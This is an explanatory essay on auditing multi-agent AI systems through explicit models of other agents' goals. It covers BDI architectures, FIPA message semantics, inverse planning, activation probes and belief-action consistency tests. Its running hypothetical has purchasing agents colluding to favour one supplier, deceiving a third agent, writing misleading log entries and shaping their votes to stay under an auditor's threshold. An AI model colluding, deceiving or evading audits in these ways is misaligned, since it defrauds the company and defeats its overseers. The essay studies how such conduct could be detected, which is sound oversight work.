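# Should multi-agent AI systems be required to represent other agents' goals explicitly for auditing?

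## What it means to represent another agent's goals explicitly

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs (agents) that act in a shared setting, where how well each one does depends partly on what the others do. Companies now build many such systems from large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text that can also plan and operate software. An agent usually does better if it can anticipate the others, so it may form a model of what they want, what they believe and what they are about to do. An auditor, whose job is to check from outside that the system does what its owner intended, might want to see those models. The proposal is therefore to require agents to represent other agents' goals explicitly, in a form that auditors can read. Nobody has tested such a requirement as a whole, and "explicitly" could mean several different things.

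Suppose a company uses three AI agents, A, B and C, to do its purchasing. For each order, the agents read the suppliers' bids, exchange messages and decide by majority vote. The company wants the lowest total cost at acceptable quality. Lately supplier X has won many orders at higher prices than its rival Y, and an auditor suspects that A and B secretly favour X. C is honest, as far as anyone knows, but A and B can outvote it on every order. Does A or C have a model of what B wants, and if so, where would the auditor look for it?

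### Theory of mind and opponent modelling

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence their behavior. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an everyday example: someone walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it, and an onlooker concludes that the person is hungry. The classic test uses a false belief. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket because she believes the marble is still there. A child who says she will look in the box is answering from where the marble is, not from where Sally believes it is.

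The test works only if the belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could give the right answer just by knowing where the marble was. Similarly, if C's records contain the line "B wants the lowest cost", an auditor can't tell from that line whether C studied B's behaviour or copied the company's instructions.

*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews a dispute about how people do this. On one account, people hold something like small theories about others and test them against experience. On another, they reason from the other person's beliefs and desires to see what they themselves would do. A third account posits a specialised module in the brain. An auditor could print out a stock of theories, but a simulation may leave no record except its result. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence yet about another agent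 should start by simulating it. An LLM agent that worked this way might predict B fairly well without ever producing a sentence about B's goals.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in some of the history of the interaction and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its general type of behaviour, or its goals and plans. A model of another agent therefore need not contain any goals. In fictitious play, one of the oldest methods, a player counts how often the opponent has made each move and treats the frequencies as probabilities. If B voted for X in 12 of the last 14 orders, fictitious play puts the chance of another such vote at 12/14, or about 0.86, without representing why B votes for X.

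A model of another agent can be easy to read and still not represent that agent's goals. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) represents an agent as Python code that reproduces its habits. An LLM writes candidate programs, and a statistical procedure gives more weight to those that match the agent's observed actions. An auditor could follow such a program line by line and find only rules such as "if X has submitted a bid, vote for X".

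Models can also nest, since C may model what B believes about C. Albrecht and Stone describe research in which people playing games reasoned about one and a half levels deep on average, and experiments with artificial agents in which going deeper than two levels brought no significant benefit. A legal requirement would also need a depth limit, and one or two levels seems sensible.

Goals need to be distinguished from beliefs and intentions. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes beliefs as an agent's possibly inaccurate view of the world, itself and other agents. Desires (here, goals) are the outcomes the agent wants, and they may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing, and they must be consistent with one another. B might believe that X's parts rarely fail, want both a low price and a win for X,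 and intend to vote for X this afternoon. An auditor can predict today's vote from a correct entry about B's intention, but needs a correct entry about B's goal to also predict what B will do if X doubles its price. The goal is therefore more valuable to record, and also harder to get right.

Saying that an agent has goals, beliefs or intentions doesn't imply that it has experiences. A belief here can be a row in a database. An attribution is a claim, made by anyone, that a particular agent has a particular goal, belief or intention. An explicit other-agent model is a separate, readable record in which one agent states its attributions about another.

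### Five places where the model may sit

| Place | Who can read it | Must the agent use it when acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated data structure | Anyone with access to the program's memory and documentation | Mostly; the program acts through these structures |
| Variable in a planner | Anyone who can export the planner's state and knows what the numbers stand for | Yes, if a fixed rule turns the variable into action |
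| Answer on request | Anyone with permission to question the agent | No |
| Reasoning trace | Whoever stores the text, usually the developer or operator | No, though the text can influence what follows |
| Activations | People with access to the model's internals and a tool for decoding them | The model computes with them, but any one decodable item may play no part |

The standard example of a dedicated data structure is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe a program with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, plus a queue of incoming events. The program runs in a loop in which it reads the queue, generates options, adds the ones it selects to its intentions, and carries out an action if an intention calls for one at that moment. Then it collects new events and drops whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve.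 Rao and Georgeff note that a system could behave this way without separate stores. They wanted them anyway, for reasons that make up most of today's case for auditability: identifiable beliefs, desires and intentions help when a system has to communicate with people or other programs, and they expected such a system to be easier to build, maintain and verify.

Their main application was an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as sequencing and modelling the wind, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. The sequencing agent kept to a landing order until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its assigned time. An inspector who wanted to know why the order had changed could, in principle, look up which belief had changed.

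A BDI agent's beliefs can cover other agents' goals, but the loop doesn't require this. Even if the agent stores a belief about B, the loop consults it only if the conditions of some plan mention it. To make the system fast enough, Rao and Georgeff also limited the belief store to plain facts, with no "or" and no "if". C could store "B favours X" but not the more careful "B favours X or has seen better quality data".

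Probabilistic planners can represent that sort of doubt. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that cannot see the full state of the world and so assigns a probability to each possible state. In the ordinary version, other agents appear only as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) includes them in the state itself. Each state becomes a pair (*s*, *m*), where *s* describes the physical world and *m* is a possible model of the other agent, which may include that agent's own beliefs and preferences. The solution maps the planner's probabilities over these pairs to actions, so the planner's model of the other agent is built into how it chooses what to do.

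With made-up numbers, the updating looks like this. C starts with a probability of 0.1 that B wants X to win regardless of cost. If B has that goal, it votes for a dearer X nine times in ten. If B wants the lowest total cost, it still does so two times in ten, because quality sometimes justifies the price. B now votes for a dearer X, and Bayes' rule gives

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.33.

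A second such vote raises the probability to 0.69, and a third to 0.91. An auditor who finds 0.69 in C's planner should also ask for the prior of 0.1 and the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2, because different assumptions would have produced a different probability from the same votes. Beliefs about beliefs can also nest without end, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's agents can in general compute only approximate solutions.

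Some recent LLM systems still represent the other agent's goal as an explicit variable, but connect it less tightly to their actions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale et al., 2026) describes a robot that assembles a structure with a human partner. Each has seen only a private two-dimensional view of the target. For every view the human might have, an LLM predicts what the human would do and compares that with what the human did. The resulting probabilities go to the robot's planner. In a pilot with five participants, the robot needed fewer steps with this module than without it, so the planner presumably used the probabilities to some extent. But the planner is also an LLM, and no rule requires it to use them.

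*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the tie between an agent's estimate of its partner's goal and its actions matters. The agent works alongside a partner in the cooking game Overcooked and keeps a probability for each task the partner may be doing. In the most open kitchen, it identified the partner's task correctly 79% of the time, compared with 78% for a rival agent. Yet when the rival had the partner's task right, it still chose or continued a task that did not fit in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for the new agent. The difference came mainly from a fixed rule that interrupts the agent's current task when the partner's behaviour contradicts the estimate. When Goel and colleagues supplied the same estimate only as text in the LLM planner's prompt, the average score with one group of partners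 was 1,190; with only the interrupt rule, it was 1,405. Scores varied a lot between runs, and the text did better than the rule in one of the nine settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

This failure of actions to follow from stated or internal beliefs is called the belief-action gap. It is related to the distinction between literal theory of mind, which is the ability to answer correctly what another agent believes or will do, and functional theory of mind, which is the ability to adapt one's own actions well to those beliefs or actions. An auditor who asks C "What does B want?" gets a stated belief and tests only literal theory of mind. C may compose that answer only when asked, long after the vote.

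A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, is at least written before the vote. The model may include a line such as "B will push for X again", but it may equally write nothing about B, since nobody asked it to.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes its input. If someone can decode a hidden fact from them, such as another agent's type, the model has an internal belief about that fact, whether or not it reports it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested LLMs in repeated games against an opponent of one of two types, looking for the opponent's type in both the models' activations and their answers. The models could infer the opponent's strategy in isolation, but when they had to combine several steps of inference to identify the type, neither the activations nor the answers revealed it reliably. Inspecting a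 model's activations therefore won't help an auditor if the model never combined the clues about the other agent.

### What an auditor would have to establish

Deception is the hardest charge to prove. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) defines it by the deceiver's intention to make a target believe something the deceiver believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal. Suppose A tells C that Y missed three deliveries last year, and the delivery records show none. The auditor would have to establish that A believed the claim was false, meant C to believe it, and had something to gain if C did. If A had misread a spreadsheet, the message and the harm would be the same, but A would not have deceived C. The auditor therefore has to determine what A believed. An older standard for agent messages, which defined them by the sender's beliefs and intentions, failed because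 this is difficult to do.

Collusion is coordination by some agents towards an aim that harms the system's intended objective or the people it serves. To show collusion here, the auditor must find a link between A's choices and B's that shared information does not explain, an aim they share, and harm. The harm is easy to find. If X charged 104,000 for an order that Y would have filled for 97,000 at the same quality, the company lost 7,000. The link is harder to establish, since A and B may vote alike because they read the same bids, or because they run on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes.

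Agents can fail to coordinate even when none of them has bad intentions. Suppose that all three agents are honest, that Y offers a discount to any buyer who asks before noon, and that each agent assumes another will ask. The company pays 97,000 when it could have paid 92,000. The 5,000 difference is called regret, which is the shortfall from the best outcome, or from a reference outcome, under the intended objective. Comparing the outcome with the reference is enough to establish the failure, but explaining it requires more information, because C may have misjudged what A would do, or may have judged it correctly and then failed to act on it, and these two problems need different fixes.

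### How to read a detector's score

Much of the evidence on deception and collusion comes from detectors, so how researchers score them matters. One common detector is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's internal activations. To build one for the purchasing agents, the auditor might stage a few hundred orders in which A has instructions to favour X and a few hundred in which it has none. The auditor would then record A's activations and fit a weighted sum that is high for the rigged orders and low for the honest ones. The auditor has to know which staged orders were rigged, and has to assume that secret favouritism in real orders produces similar activations.

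AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A coin flip would get 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.0. Suppose the probe gives three rigged orders scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest orders scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rigged order scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one rigged and one honest order, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

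The company's lawyers will care more about recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of rigged orders the probe catches when only a set share of honest orders may raise an alarm. If no honest order may raise an alarm, the threshold must be above 0.8, and the probe catches one of the three rigged orders. If one honest order in four may raise an alarm, the threshold can drop to 0.4, and the same probe, with the same AUROC, catches all three.

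Alarms are even less reliable when rigged orders are rare. If 100 of 10,000 orders are rigged, a detector with 50% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 50 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

### Four possible requirements, and the alternative

The obvious alternative is to audit conduct alone: bids, votes, messages and payments. That is enough to measure the overpayment and to test whether A and B vote together more than the bids would explain. An auditor could also try to infer goals from conduct. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to observe simple agents moving around a grid and predict what they would do next. The network learned to infer the agents' goals and allow for their false beliefs from behaviour alone. Rabinowitz and colleagues presented this as a way to make agents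 understandable without rebuilding them to expose their internal states, so it is a direct alternative to requiring explicit models. However, Mao and colleagues report a critic's calculation that the network needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. Its conclusions about B's goals would also still be the observer's attributions, and would not show what A and C thought of B at the time.

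Leaving aside what the law now asks for, a requirement to go beyond conduct could take four forms.

Regulators could require developers to build agents around an explicit model, such as the BDI design with an LLM inside it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes one possible arrangement, in which the LLM may propose beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding program adopts, monitors and revises them under explicit rules. The program can then run checks at fixed points. A filter could stop "vote for X" from becoming an intention until C has recorded a view of what A and B want, and a monitor could cancel the intention if that view changes. This approach ties the record to action more tightly than the others do, but it would force many developers to redesign their systems.

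**Log a model at each consequential decision.** The agents stay as they are, but before each vote they must write down what they take the others to want. An entry by C might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Order 1043, steel brackets |
| Recorded by | C, before voting |
| About | B |
| Attributed goal | X wins the order, even at a higher price |
| Probability | 0.69 |
| Main alternative | B wants the lowest total cost and rates X's quality highly (0.31) |
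| Evidence | B voted for X on orders 1038 and 1041, where Y bid less |
| Prediction | B will vote for X on this order |
| Effect on C's action | C requested an independent quality report |

The auditor can check the evidence against the order files and the prediction against B's next vote. To check the last line, the auditor could rerun the decision with a different attributed goal and see whether C still asks for the report. The attributed goal is the only part that the auditor can't compare directly with anything.

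Who wrote the entry also matters a great deal. C's entry is something like a witness statement. If A is colluding with B, A has a strong incentive to record "B wants the lowest total cost, 0.95". Even that entry would be of some use. A few more votes by B for an overpriced X should lower the figure, and if it stays at 0.95, A is either not updating its model of B or not recording the model it acts on.

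*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tested a format close to such a log. Three LLM agents delivered food, medicine and security to city districts, and in some runs each had to write a private section headed "Beliefs on Others" before acting. The effect on coordination was inconsistent. Stronger models sometimes predicted the other agents well, while weaker ones often predicted wrongly and got in each other's way. The models were several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents can do, but it suggests that the writing requirement can change the behaviour it is meant to document. Keeping the section private also matters, because if B could read C's entry, B would know that it was under suspicion, and if A and B could read each other's, the log would give them a new way to coordinate.

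An agent could answer an auditor's questions about other agents. This takes little effort and is flexible, since the auditor can follow up on whatever looks odd ("Why did you expect B to vote for X?"). However, the agent states its beliefs only after the fact, and if it has something to hide, it can tailor its answer to the question.

A company could give auditors access to its agents' internals. The auditor would then run probes on the agents' activations instead of relying on what the agents report. However, the auditor would be the one attributing goals, subject to the probe's error rate. The company may also be unable to grant access if it rents its models from a developer who keeps the internals private.

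## What theory says can be checked

An auditor can enforce a rule about agents' beliefs only if someone outside the agents can find out what they believe. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s, when they tried to give agents from different companies a common language. They defined each type of message by what the sender had to believe and intend, and some types also required the sender to have a belief about what the receiver believed or wanted. This is the closest precedent for requiring explicit models of other agents, and nobody found a way to check whether agents complied.

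### Messages defined by beliefs

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), an early language for agents, defined the meaning of its messages only informally until *Semantics for an Agent Communication Language* tied each message type to states of the agent. In *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, Sadek, Bretier and Panaget proposed a more ambitious language, France Télécom's Arcol, to the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which drew up standards for agents. Arcol came from a system that held conversations with people, and France Télécom was demonstrating it on a directory of telephone services. Such an agent has little reason to lie to the caller, which may be why the language assumed that agents were sincere.

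FIPA adopted most of this approach. The basic message is "inform", and in the 2002 version of the standard, FIPA (2002) defines it as follows, for an agent *i* that informs an agent *j* of a statement φ:

Preconditions: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that *j* either believes φ or believes its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* leans towards one of them without being sure.

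Suppose A falsely tells C that Y missed three deliveries last year. This breaks the standard if A is lying but not if A is honestly mistaken, because the first precondition is that A believes what it tells C.

The second precondition is that A must not already believe that C has an opinion on the matter, since there would be no point in telling C something it knows. FIPA notes that the sender need not find out what the receiver knows, so A meets the condition if it has never considered the question. Sadek and colleagues' prose summary of Arcol is stricter, requiring the sender to believe that the receiver does *not* believe the statement. An auditor would look for an entry about C in A's memory under the stricter wording, and for the absence of one under FIPA's.

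The third condition is that A intends C to come to believe the statement. Under FIPA, whether C does believe it depends on C's trust in A's sincerity and reliability.

Other message types do require a positive belief about the receiver. To "confirm" something, the sender must believe that the receiver is unsure of it. To "disconfirm" something, the sender must believe that the receiver accepts it or is unsure. To "request" an action, the sender must believe that the receiver does not already have the goal of performing it, so every request implies a small claim about the receiver's goals. Under FIPA, anyone who observes a message may also conclude that its lasting preconditions hold. An archive of messages would therefore also have recorded what the agents believed about one another, without extra work.

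That works only if the agents are sincere. FIPA concedes in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and puts such cases outside the standard's scope. The underlying logic also assumes that an agent has a belief or intention exactly when it believes it does, so agents are never wrong about their own minds. An auditor can't assume this of LLM agents, whose stated and internal beliefs can differ.

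In practice, developers could use the message types and ignore the conditions. According to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, JADE, a software platform for building FIPA-style agents, did not explicitly take the meaning of messages into account. The add-on does check messages for consistency, but the guide's example of a basic check is that an "inform" message must contain a statement and not an action, so A could pass that check with any lie about Y.

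### Why nobody could verify compliance

Singh argued in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that a standard cannot rest on beliefs and intentions alone. Nobody can verify them without seeing how an agent works inside, and under the theories then available, even someone who knew exactly how an agent was built could not determine its beliefs uniquely.

Singh had made the case for the second, more surprising claim in 1998, using the example of an agent that announces that it is raining. To settle whether the agent believes this, a standards body could rule that an agent believes it is raining only if a data structure called "beliefs" contains the word "raining". Most practical agents have no such structure, so the rule would exclude them. Worse, two agents could have identical "beliefs" structures but act so differently, because the rest of their programs differ, that an observer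 couldn't say for sure whether they had the same beliefs. But without the rule, anyone can claim anything about what an agent believes.

Suppose A and C have both stored the line "B favours X". When C's program finds this line, it orders an independent quality report. A's program either never consults the line or treats it as a cue to vote with B. A and C may share a belief and differ only in what they want, but then the auditor needs to know A's goal to interpret A's belief, and A's goal is what the auditor was investigating.

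If a data structure represents whatever its designer says it represents, the designer can show compliance by writing a comment in the code. A logging rule that only required agents to fill in a field called "attributed goal" would have the same weakness.

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked whether a given program respects a language's defined meaning every time it sends a message. Checking the form of the messages is trivial. To check their meaning, the verifier has to treat "the sender believes φ" as a specification and prove that the program satisfies it. Nobody could begin this proof for FIPA's language, because nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's kind of beliefs and intentions to a program. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues described the same obstacle in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*.

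Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that he could define from the program itself. An agent's state consists of its position in its program and the contents of its memory. Agent *i* knows φ at a given moment, written Kᵢφ, if φ holds at every moment of the system's run at which *i* is in that same state. The rule for "inform" then becomes:

If *i* informs *j* that φ, then Kᵢφ.

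Wooldridge gives the example of an eight-line program that sets a variable *x* to 5, raises it one step at a time to 7, and then announces that *x* is greater than 6. Another line announces that *x* is not 5, which would be false at that point, but execution always skips it. A verifier can prove from the text that the program never announces anything it doesn't know to be true. For this, the agent needs only a state that carries the information, not a database of beliefs.

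This definition makes verification possible, but it doesn't let an auditor distinguish lies from honest mistakes. An agent can only know what is true, so A breaks the rule whether it lies about Y's deliveries or is mistaken about them. Wooldridge's language can express what agents know and which actions they will perform or avoid, but it has no term for what they want. A verifier could in principle prove that C knows how B will vote, but not even state that C knows B's goal.

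### Public commitments instead of private beliefs

Singh proposed to define messages by what they commit the sender to in public. In an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the person had in mind, and pressing "submit" in an online shop authorises the charge. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor and a surrounding group with its own rules. When agent *x* informs agent *y* of a statement *p*, it takes on three commitments:

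| Commitment | Singh's notation | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | C(*x*, *y*, *p*) | A owes C an accurate account of Y's deliveries |
| The sender believes it | C(*x*, *y*, *x*B*p*) | A owes C a sincere one |
| The sender has reason to know it | C(*x*, *G*, inform(*x*, *y*, *p*) ⇝ *p*) | A owes the whole group, *G*, good grounds for speaking |

The delivery records show whether A met the first commitment, without any theory of A's mind. Further commitments can specify what happens after a breach, for example that A must correct the message before the vote. The second commitment concerns a private belief, and Singh accepts that agents in an open system generally can't tell whether another agent is sincere. But he notes that contradictory statements made at about the same time can expose insincerity.

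Logs could supply that evidence. If A tells C that Y missed three deliveries, but A's own log entry for the same order puts Y's delivery record at 100%, A has contradicted itself in writing. The auditor can prove this without knowing which statement A believed, if either. The same reasoning applies to entries about other agents. If C's entry "B wants X to win even at a higher price" is read as a report of C's inner state, all of Singh's objections apply to it. If the rules instead treat it as a commitment, C must have evidence for it, C's other statements must agree with it, and B's later votes must support it.

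This is probably the most defensible way to read an explicit other-agent model, but it doesn't catch everything. A and B could favour X without sending any false messages. To detect that, the company would have to write a commitment about the votes themselves, such as "choose the lowest total cost at acceptable quality", and compare outcomes with it, which is essentially what regret-based audits do. An agent could also deceive C without breaking the first commitment if it made only true statements and kept consistent logs but chose which facts to mention.

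### Do code, logs or activations answer the objection now?

When these arguments appeared, one company often could not see inside another company's agent at all. A regulator today could require access, so the question is how much that would change.

With access to the code, a verifier might prove facts about the software around the model, such as that no vote can go out before C has written an entry about B, or that the entry always reaches the model that casts the vote. But the model is a very large set of numerical weights, and no line in it corresponds to "B favours X". Wooldridge's definition of knowledge still makes sense for an LLM, since the model's state at the time of the vote either guarantees that B favours X or doesn't, but nobody can go through all the situations that would produce that state. BDI agents are easier to check, because an auditor can see which plans consult which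 beliefs.

Logs alone can't settle Singh's case, because A and C can write the same entry and use it differently. An auditor can tell the two apart by rerunning the system with the entry altered. Suppose the auditor runs the same order 200 times with C's entry intact and 200 times with "B favours X" changed to "B wants the lowest total cost". If C asks for a quality report in 150 runs with the original entry and 30 with the altered one, the entry clearly affects what C does. If the same test on A shows that it votes for X equally often either way, A's entry doesn't affect its vote, at least for orders like this one. The test doesn't prove that C has a belief, but it measures how the entry affects C's behaviour, which matters more for most purposes. The method requires the company to keep the exact model version and inputs, and it covers only the situations that the auditor reruns.

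Activations come closest to Wooldridge's idea of a state that carries information. But the probes that decode this information learn from labelled examples. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that the labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to treat a probe's output as the model's own belief.

What an auditor can verify therefore depends on what the auditor can see. In *Verification and Compliance Testing*, Guerin and Pitt (2003) described a framework with several notions of verification for this field, and argued that agents need such testing to take responsibility for legally binding contracts. A requirement to record other agents' goals would have to specify which notion it relies on. The methods described so far can verify that an entry changes the vote, but not that it is sincere.

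### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

An auditor could ignore what agents say about each other and infer their goals from what they do. The classic method is Bayesian inverse planning. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would serve it; inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goals would make them sensible:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(action 1 | goal) × P(action 2 | goal) × …

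The probabilities of the actions come from an assumption about how reliably agents pursue their goals. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard form for people walking through a network of paths. The probability that a walker steps to point *v* on the way to goal *g* is proportional to exp(−β × distance from *v* to *g*), where β controls how purposefully people walk. Suppose a walker heading for a café has only two possible steps, one to a point two blocks from the café and the other to a point four blocks from it. The walker chooses the closer point 73% of the time when β is 0.5 and 98% when β is 2. When β is 0, the walker moves at random, so an observer can't infer anything about the goal from the steps.

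In the purchasing case, the auditor wants to know whether B secretly wants X to win. Suppose the auditor gives this a prior probability of 5%. When X is also the cheapest supplier, B chooses X with probability 0.95 if it has the secret goal and 0.90 if it is honest, since even an honest agent sometimes has a reason to choose someone else. After three such choices, the probability of a secret goal is

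0.05 × 0.95³ / (0.05 × 0.95³ + 0.95 × 0.90³) = 0.058,

or about 6%. Three votes for X have told the auditor almost nothing, because an honest agent would have cast them too.

Then B votes for X on an order where X is more expensive. Suppose an agent with the secret goal does this with probability 0.95, and an honest one with probability 0.05. That single vote raises the probability that B has the secret goal from about 6% to about 54%. It gives as much evidence as 54 or 55 further votes for X when X has the lowest price. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore look for orders on which the two goals would lead to different votes, or create some, instead of collecting thousands of routine votes.

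The 54% depends heavily on how often honest agents are assumed to choose a more expensive X for quality reasons. If they do so one time in five, instead of one time in twenty, the same four votes give only 23%. The auditor can estimate this rate from agents known to be honest, if there are any and they face similar orders.

### Why several goals can fit the same acts

More votes of the same kind won't always settle the matter. Here are three versions of B:

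| | What B believes | What B wants | Highest extra price B will pay for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Y's parts are 10 percentage points more likely to fail than X's, and a failure costs 80,000 | Lowest total cost | 8,000 |
| B2 | Y's parts are 1 percentage point more likely to fail than X's, and a failure costs 800,000 | Lowest total cost | 8,000 |
| B3 | X and Y are equally reliable | X to win, which B values at 8,000 | 8,000 |

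B1, B2 and B3 all vote for X when it costs 7,000 more than Y and for Y when it costs 9,000 more. They also vote the same way at every other price, so an auditor who sees only prices and votes cannot tell them apart. B1 and B2 may be badly mistaken about the parts, but only B3 is working for X. Each vote depends on both a belief and a goal, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. As Doering and colleagues put it, any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states.

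Bayes' rule doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the auditor starts with a 5% probability that the agent has the secret goal, 10% that it is honest but wrongly believes X is much more reliable, and 85% that it is an ordinary honest agent. The mistaken agent votes exactly as the secretly biased one does. After the same four votes, the probabilities are about 27%, 53% and 20%. Further votes for a more expensive X will eventually rule out the ordinary honest agent, but the mistaken agent will always be twice as likely as the biased one, because that was the ratio at the start.

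To separate them, the auditor has to change the situation. If Y offers a credible warranty that covers the full cost of any failure, B1 and B2 no longer have a reason to pay more for X, but B3 still does. An explicit record could also help. If B had to write down its estimate of the two failure rates before voting, the auditor could compare the estimate with the warranty claims. B3 could lie and write down B1's beliefs, but it would then reveal the lie unless it behaved like B1 once Y offered the warranty.

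An agent that knows how the auditor reasons could also vote for X only when X's bid is the lowest, which would keep the auditor's estimate near 6%. This would limit the damage, because B couldn't direct much extra money to X without sometimes choosing a higher bid.

### Learned observers

Inverse planning requires someone to specify the possible goals and how agents pursue them. Rabinowitz and colleagues' observer network, ToMnet, learns these from examples instead. One part of the network condenses an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers describing its character. A second part condenses what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

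In the simplest experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues created populations of agents that chose among five actions at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. In some populations each agent nearly always made the same move, while agents in others were much less predictable. An observer trained on 1,000 agents from one population learned to make nearly the best possible predictions about new agents from that population. Its predictions got worse when the agents came from a different population, because it had learned what to expect from the first. An auditor's observer trained only on honest purchasing agents would have the same problem with a colluding one. Training on a mixture of populations helped, but the auditor would first need examples of collusion to include.

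ToMnet could also learn to report what the observed agents believed about the locations of objects. For those experiments, Rabinowitz and colleagues had trained the agents to estimate the locations, and ToMnet learned from these estimates. So although ToMnet can predict behaviour without the observed agents' cooperation, its readable reports of their beliefs depended on agents built to output them.

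Doering and colleagues use explicit beliefs and goals to predict where simulated pedestrians will go. Each pedestrian walks to one of 24 places, in categories such as food and classes. Pedestrians have stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. An observer network must first estimate these preferences and beliefs as separate lists of probabilities, then predict the destination from those lists and the current path. Anyone can read the lists, or edit them to see how the prediction changes.

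This readability didn't reduce accuracy. When the whole path was visible and the patterns of false belief were absent from training, the network predicted the right destination 52% of the time. A comparison network with the same training signals, which could predict from unreadable internal summaries, was right 44% of the time. An inverse planner that was given the pedestrians' method of choosing routes was right 94% of the time. With only half the path visible and patterns of belief seen in training, the readable network and the planner were about equal, at 36% and 35%.

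The beliefs were much harder to recover than the preferences. The network classified 76% of the belief entries correctly, but no pedestrian believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so a program that always answered "open" would have scored at least 79%. The network's F1 score on the false beliefs was 33%, where 100% is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged places that the pedestrian really thought closed with the share of such places that the network flagged. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief list, accuracy in predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point. Yet marking the true destination as closed in the list lowered the network's estimate that the pedestrian would go there. Auditors should be careful with a readout like this, since editing it can change the network's predictions sensibly even when it is a poor account of what the observed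 agent believes.

Doering and colleagues could measure all this only because they had built the pedestrians and knew their beliefs. They note that without this knowledge, nobody can tell a model that infers mental states from one that has learned something correlated with them. They also assume that walkers take nearly the shortest path, and warn that adversarial routes would break the link between intention and behaviour. A colluding agent has good reason to take such a route.

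### Testing a stated belief against actions

Yamin and colleagues ask whether an LLM's actions could have come from an agent that really held a belief the LLM has stated. They don't need to know what the agent wants, which makes the method attractive for auditing.

Each test case has some evidence *x* and a claim. The experimenters know whether the claim is true (θ = 1) or false (θ = 0), but the model doesn't. In one conversation, the model sees the evidence and states a probability *p* that θ = 1. In a separate conversation, it sees the same evidence and chooses an action *a*. The conversations are separate so that stating a belief can't influence the action.

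The first test is whether the stated belief contains everything the agent knows that matters to its decision. If it does, then among cases with the same stated belief, the action should carry no further information about the truth:

P(θ = 1 | *p*, *a*) = P(θ = 1 | *p*)

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability of heart disease to each of 200 patients, and 120 of them turn out to have it. The model diagnosed the disease in 100 of these patients, of whom 80 had it, and ruled it out in the other 100, of whom 40 had it. Its diagnoses separated the patients into groups with disease rates of 80% and 40%, even though it gave every patient the same probability. The diagnoses therefore reflected information missing from its probabilities. Checking only the model's calibration, which is whether events happen as often as it predicts, would have missed this.

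An agent that states random numbers and acts at random would pass the first test, as Yamin and colleagues point out. So the second test asks whether actions shift systematically with the stated belief. Let qₐ(*p*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it states *p*, and let dₐ be how much more valuable that action is to the agent when θ = 1 than when θ = 0. Then for any two stated beliefs *p* < *p*′,

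Σₐ qₐ(*p*) dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(*p*′) dₐ.

As the stated probability of disease rises, the agent should move towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. The test doesn't require knowing the values dₐ in advance. It searches for any values that would make the whole pattern consistent, and the agent fails if there are none. Suppose a model can only treat or not treat, and it treats 20% of patients when it states a 10% probability of disease, 70% when it states 50%, and 30% when it states 90%. No fixed preferences can explain this pattern, because the rise from 20% to 70% is inconsistent with treatment being worth more for the healthy, and the drop from 70% to 30% is inconsistent with it being worth more for the ill.

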